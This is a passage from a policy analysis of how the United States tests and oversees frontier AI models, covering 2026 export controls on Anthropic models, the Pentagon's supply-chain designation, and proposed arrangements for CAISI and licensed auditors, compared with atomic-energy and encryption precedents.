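The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on its powers over technologies essential to national security and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence a factual basis. But Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised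 companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. The new rule also covered foreigners everywhere, including Canadians and Anthropic's foreign employees.

Commerce used an "is-informed letter," a private notice that a company needs a license. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications. Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules.

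On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls from both models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and report malicious use. He kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic had also blocked the jailbreak technique, so officials could cite a real improvement.

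Putting the tests in a civilian department did not prevent any of this. It may have made it easier to act, because Commerce controls exports and could cite its own testing center. But moving CAISI to another department would have left Lutnick with the same power. A rule requiring other departments to review the evidence, or the testers to put their findings in writing, would have made a hasty or vindictive decision harder.

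### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to give everyone access to GPT-5.6 on June 26. At the government's request, the company instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" but said OpenAI was working with the government to widen access. The company described the limit as a short-term step while officials developed a repeatable process. On July 8 the administration approved a broad release.

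OpenAI's delay is evidence against the view that the administration was only pursuing a grudge against Anthropic. Both companies had new models with strong hacking abilities, and the administration restricted both, OpenAI's for 12 days and Anthropic's for 18. But it sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order that carried criminal penalties. The difference may be fair, since Anthropic had already released its models and had reportedly refused an earlier request to wait. The Center for American Progress suspects that OpenAI agreed partly because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler gave that suspicion some support when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

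Transformer reports that CAISI had only a small part in the GPT-5.6 decisions too. Without published test results, outsiders can't tell whether the 12 days were needed for testing or for lobbying.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over how the military could use Claude, not over safety testing. Anthropic's contract terms barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses," and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of military systems. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

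The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. A supplier might, for example, change or limit a model that soldiers were relying on. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views. The Pentagon had used two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
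|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | In March the judge temporarily blocked the designation. | In April the judges refused to pause the designation. |
| Main ruling | In August the judge ruled for Anthropic, finding unconstitutional retaliation. | On September 25 the judges upheld the designation, 2-1. |
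| Next step | Axios expected the government to appeal. | On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. |

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California looked beyond the label, noting that officials had also banned defense contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. It called the record justifying the government's actions "slim." The D.C. Circuit majority, however, found "ample support" for the view that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a security risk. Anthropic's petition for rehearing argued that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

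The appeals court ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon could use these procurement powers because it is a security department with contracts to protect. Giving AI testing to a civilian agency would not have removed those powers, and Trump's order applied to civilian agencies too. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos Preview weeks after Hegseth had declared its developer, Anthropic, a risk. That is hard to reconcile with a purely technical judgment about Anthropic's products, though a department might accept a risk in one closely watched program that it would not accept everywhere.

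Anthropic had a clearer route to court against the Pentagon than against Commerce. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 law gives a company 60 days to ask the Washington appeals court to review its exclusion. The export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter anyway, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but Lutnick withdrew the controls within three weeks.

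## Which arrangements have been proposed, and do the precedents support them?

Proposals for reorganizing AI testing in the United States range from a center under the Director of National Intelligence to federally licensed private auditors. The history of atomic energy and encryption supports parts of most of them. Support is strongest for a civilian agency with enough experts of its own, and weakest for plans that let an agency judge the danger of a technology it hopes to use. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

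### How far the comparison holds

| | Atomic energy after 1946 | Encryption standards | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technology | The government owned all fissionable material and nearly every plant that made it. | Companies made the products, and anyone could use a published standard. | Companies own the leading models. Anyone can download open-weight ones. |
| Who holds the expertise | Scientists at government laboratories, many of which contractors ran | In the 1970s, mainly the NSA. By the late 1990s, universities and companies too. | Mainly the developers, though the NSA knows more about real attacks |
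| What the security agency gains from the weakness it judges | The armed forces gained nothing from fallout, but they wanted the bombs that the tests improved. | The NSA can read messages that a weak cipher protects. | The NSA can use a model's hacking abilities and the flaws it finds. |
| Whether outsiders can check the work | Rarely. Most data was secret by law, but reactor licensing was partly public. | Usually. NIST published the ciphers, though not always the reasons behind them. | For open-weight models and public tests, yes. For the classified test, no. |
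| How fast the technology changes | Over years. A reactor took years to build. | Over decades. The DES key resisted search for about 20 years. | Over months. UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. |

The biggest difference is that the government owned the plutonium, so the AEC could inspect the plants that made it, while CAISI sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A law that simply named a civilian agency as the country's AI tester would therefore give that agency much less power than Congress gave the AEC.

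Nuclear power after 1954 is a closer match, because private companies owned reactors and a government agency judged whether they were safe. The AEC's difficulty in judging an industry it was promoting is therefore more relevant to CAISI than its loss of custody of the bombs. Even so, a utility needed a license to run a reactor, and a reactor could not be copied and stolen the way an AI model can.

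Encryption is the best precedent for understanding the NSA's conflict of interest, but it doesn't show how quickly AI evaluations must be done, because NIST spent almost five years choosing AES, while AI developers replace their leading models every few months.

Two lessons hold regardless of who owns the technology or how fast it changes. First, an agency can keep formal control while others do the work, as the AEC did with the bombs. Second, a civilian body that takes secret advice needs people who can recognize bad advice and have the authority to reject it. NIST lacked such people when it accepted Dual_EC_DRBG.

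The secrecy provisions of the 1946 Act would be harder to copy. Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) call the Act a ready precedent for classifying dangerous AI research but expect legal difficulties. A rule that stops researchers from publishing is a prior restraint, which courts allow only if publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government could restrict the release of a model's weights more easily than the publication of a paper on how to train it.

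One precedent is a 1990s lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who later sued NIST. Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish an encryption program. A district court agreed that software could be protected speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court.

### Giving the work to security agencies

The National Cyber Director's office has proposed an evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence, but does not appear to have published a budget or draft law for it. The center would put testers beside analysts who study foreign hackers. The intelligence director's office coordinates other agencies and does not run hacking operations, so it would have a less direct interest in a model's abilities than the NSA does. But the director oversees the NSA, and the center's work would be secret by default.

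Such a center might contribute the kind of advice that the NSA gave IBM on DES, which probably helped strengthen the cipher's tables. The main evidence against the idea is Reagan's 1984 directive. Businesses distrusted the NSA's role under it, and Congress handed civilian standards back to NBS less than four years later. AI developers have more power to resist than those businesses had, because they can refuse to hand over their models.

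In *Under the Radar*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, proposes giving existing security agencies wider access instead of creating a new center. It estimates that developers' unreleased models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Executive Order 14409 ties its 30-day review to the date a developer plans to share a model outside the company, so the developer's staff could use a stronger model for months before the government knew about it.

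The institute offers three remedies:

- The government could interpret the voluntary framework to cover internal models.
- The president could require top companies to hand over such models to agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury.
- Companies could report regularly on what their internal models can do. The reports would go to CAISI as well as the security agencies.

The institute does not estimate the cost. It argues that hacking abilities at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5 are already "must-haves" for national security agencies, so the agencies judging a model would also want to use it. The NSA was in that position when it pressed for a shorter DES key.

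The 1946 Act is a precedent for requiring access, but the government already owned the material it was inspecting. Mark and Scher expect that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require AI developers to seek approval. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the June order rules out mandatory licensing but creates the benchmark that a licensing system would need.

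In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed leaving the final decision with the NSA and other cleared agencies but adding an outside check. Under the proposal, written by Mingyan Liu, the Defense Department would choose assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers, which universities, nonprofits and companies run for the government. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The process would resemble FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor checks a product and officials decide whether to authorize it.

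Liu accepts that another step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have secure buildings, trained staff and Defense Department contracts. The centers do not need AI companies' money, so they have nothing to gain from a lenient verdict. However, an assessor might hesitate to contradict the NSA, because it is part of the Defense Department, whose money the centers do need.

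The AEC's outside safety panel is a precedent both for and against this plan. It gave sound advice on the Fermi reactor, but the AEC kept it secret and did not follow it. An assessor's findings would therefore need to reach someone besides the NSA, such as a congressional committee. The Clipper chip is another reason for caution, because its secret reviewers vouched for the cipher but the flaw was elsewhere.

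### Writing CAISI into law

Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the AI Security and Innovation Act would nominally make CAISI permanent, but the law would expire five years after it took effect. The bill would keep the center inside NIST and call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill unanimously in June.

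The center could sign voluntary agreements with developers and run classified or unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Its director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That would make it harder for officials to keep CAISI out of meetings, as they did in 2026. But the director would have no regulatory power.

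The bill's rules on publication are weaker. The director "may" publish an evaluation, so a future White House could still press the director not to. Information a developer provides could not become public without the developer's consent. A company might argue that this rule covers test results for its unreleased model, which would make reports on American models even less likely.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year, but Congress has to approve the money separately. Transformer reports that this was the most the House's budget rules allowed the committee to authorize. The center could also hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, which would help it compete for a few senior people but not for a whole staff.

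Two other measures would also write CAISI into law:

- The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million, according to Transformer. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published it on June 4 as a discussion draft. It would also override many state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Transformer thought this had all but ended its chances in the current Congress, and the sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it as separate bills.
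- In the Senate, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February. MeriTalk reported that a version of it had passed a Senate committee in 2024. The new version would also require reports and audits from Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and from an inspector general, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

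Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. In September, St. George (2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*) did not expect a vote on AI regulation soon.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in 2025, proposes a larger plan. Its "CAISI+" would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Much of the setup money would pay for a computing center that could withstand attacks by foreign governments. The computing center would need only 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, but it would have to be secure enough to hold a model's weights and nuclear-related test questions. After three years, GAO would review whether CAISI+ was working.

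The proposal cites NIST's "successful encryption standards" as a model. That description fits AES but not Dual_EC_DRBG. The Computer Security Act of 1987 is the closest precedent for writing CAISI into law, and it supports the idea only in part. The Act gave NBS a legal claim to civilian standards that no presidential directive could cancel. But it provided no money, and within two years NIST had signed an agreement that let the NSA stall its projects. The AI Security and Innovation Act authorizes money but does not stop CAISI from signing a similar agreement.

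### Moving CAISI out of NIST

The draft Great American AI Act would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow but not require the Commerce Secretary to study such a move. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department, because Commerce's mission of economic growth could conflict with safety. None of these ideas has a public cost estimate.

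Congress's decision to break up the AEC supports separating testing from promotion. But moving CAISI to another office in Commerce would not separate them, since the same secretary would still promote the industry and oversee the tester. CAISI might even be worse off outside NIST, which has long experience of measuring products without regulating them.

The Energy Department could offer classified nuclear information, supercomputers and staff who already know how to test models with classified questions. Its nuclear agency's work with Anthropic is the best evidence for moving CAISI there. The best evidence against the move is the record of the department's predecessor, the AEC, because the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and could likewise end up judging its own partners' products. Moving CAISI to the War Department would put the whole program in the same department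 as the NSA. The State Department has diplomatic expertise but no laboratories comparable to the Energy Department's.

### A national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes solving CAISI's hiring problem by creating a new federally funded research center under the Commerce Department. At AI companies, researchers with new doctorates often earn twice the normal federal pay limit, and senior researchers earn five times as much. A university or nonprofit running the laboratory could pay more than the government, though probably less than the companies. It could also offer researchers interesting problems and the freedom to publish.

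A small laboratory with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full laboratory, the proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. CAISI would oversee the laboratory, and the two would exchange staff. Setting it up would take about 18 months, long enough for developers to release and replace several generations of AI models.

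The AEC's laboratories show that this kind of institution can last, do good science and even challenge its sponsor in public. But the AEC's reactor promoters controlled the budget for safety research. The new laboratory could have the same problem, because it would be expected both to find security risks and to help promote American AI exports. A separate budget for testing would reduce that risk. The proposal lists other dangers, including micromanagement by the sponsoring department and such centers' tendency to expand beyond their original job.

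### Licensed private auditors

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have put CAISI's director in charge of licensing private auditors, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

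The auditing requirement applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire a licensed auditor to judge whether it manages catastrophic risks well enough. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An audit would work as follows:

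1. At least every six months, the auditor sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor how it will fix any problems. The auditor then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are good enough.
3. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response and the auditor's opinion. It also publishes the report, with any sensitive passages removed and a reason for each removal.
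4. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days and later for renewable periods of 90 days. Congress would have to receive the order within three days, unclassified as far as possible, with a classified annex if necessary. A longer suspension would require written findings, and the developer could challenge it in court. The bill would also ban officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That ban might have stopped Commerce from using a private export control letter against Anthropic in June, depending on how a court interpreted the department's reasons.

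King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that auditors can update their methods more easily than Congress can update technical rules. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likes the competition between auditors and the government's power to revoke a license. But the developer would choose its auditor and presumably pay for the audit, so an auditor known for harsh reports might lose clients. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly GAO report on how independent the auditors are. It also protects auditors from most lawsuits, which removes one reason for them to be careful.

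The auditors would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is a value judgment about what risks the public should accept, and voters cannot remove a private auditor who gets it wrong.

Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes a simpler plan that needs no new law. Private evaluators would build and run the tests, while government agencies would choose the dangers to test for, interpret the results and act on them. Scale AI sells such tests, so it would profit from the plan, but its DualChem project with CAISI shows that this division of labor can work for a single benchmark.

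The AES competition supports the idea that rival experts find each other's mistakes. But those rivals attacked the same published ciphers, while each AI developer would hire its own auditor to examine secret material. The Calvert Cliffs ruling faulted the AEC for relying on other agencies' standards, and an Under Secretary who simply filed the auditors' reports would make a similar mistake. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order extra audits to check earlier findings, but someone at Commerce would need enough expertise to know when one is needed.

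### A civilian lead with a classified annex

Under one arrangement, a civilian agency would lead and security agencies would run a classified part. The civilian agency would hold the agreements with developers, run the unclassified tests and publish the results. The NSA and the Energy Department would run tests that require classified information and send their findings to cleared staff at the civilian agency, which would issue a single verdict. The 2024 memorandum came close to this system and both House bills contain parts of it, but no pending bill sets it out fully.

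Suppose a model scored below the public threshold for hacking, but the NSA found that it could get past defenses on military networks. The civilian agency could announce that the model needed further safeguards and leave the details in the annex. The public could not check those details, but it would know which agency was responsible for the decision.

The cost would depend on how much of its own secure space and computing the civilian agency needed. The federation's estimate for CAISI+ is probably the best guide. The main objection is that security agencies could control the verdict by deciding what goes into the annex.

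Congress's 1946 compromise is the best precedent for this plan, because it let military officers appeal the Atomic Energy Commission's decisions but not overrule them. The 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA also allowed appeals, but it let the NSA win by delaying. An AI law could prevent such delays by letting the civilian agency publish after a fixed period, say ten days, unless the president objected in writing.

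### Safeguards that work in any agency

Some protections would help wherever Congress or the president put the testing. The table shows how far the two House bills provide them.

| Safeguard | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Different bodies set the threshold and test the model | No. CAISI would lead the work of defining covered systems and would also test them. | Mostly. Commerce would set minimum rules, and private auditors would judge each company. |
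| In-house experts | Up to 15 on higher pay | Expert panels on licensing, but no set number of staff |
| Published criteria | A public definition of covered systems | Public rules, with limits on company size in the law |
| Dissent on the record | Not required | Not required, though longer suspensions need written reasons |
| Reports to Congress | Yearly | Yearly on safety incidents and on auditors' independence, twice yearly on emergency orders |
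| Fixed term for the head | No | No |

An official who both sets the threshold and applies it could choose a score to suit a particular model. The federation's objection to the NSA's double role applies equally to CAISI under the AI Security and Innovation Act. A separate body could set the threshold before testing began. But this would slow changes to the threshold, which is a drawback when models improve every few months.

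The other safeguards depend on in-house expertise, as NIST's experience with Dual_EC_DRBG showed. That expertise is also the most expensive safeguard, because it requires annual funding and not just a clause in a law.

Publishing criteria would require little by comparison. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to release a model as capable as Mythos. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for early access to models based on what an organization does. A hospital network or power company could then see whether it qualified as a trusted partner and object if the government turned it down.

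A written record of dissent would help Congress and the courts learn whether officials ignored a warning. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before suspending a model for longer, but could ignore the advice without telling anyone. Requiring the Secretary to send the advice to Congress with the order would fix that, though some testers might write more cautiously if they knew politicians would read their work.

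Reports to Congress are useful when the people reading them can ask for more information. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had its own staff and access to secrets, got the military's fallout findings released. By contrast, the House held a single hearing on the 1989 agreement, and the terms did not change. A yearly report on CAISI's budget and goals would probably have little effect unless a committee had staff with security clearances to follow it up.

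Fixed terms are the weakest safeguard by themselves. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump fired James Comey less than four years into it. AEC commissioners had stronger protection because the president needed a reason to remove them. The Supreme Court has since limited Congress's power to grant such protection, ruling in 2020 that the president could fire the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, though a testing center with no regulatory power might be a different case. A fixed term would still make it more awkward to remove a CAISI director after four days, especially if the law required the president to give Congress a reason.
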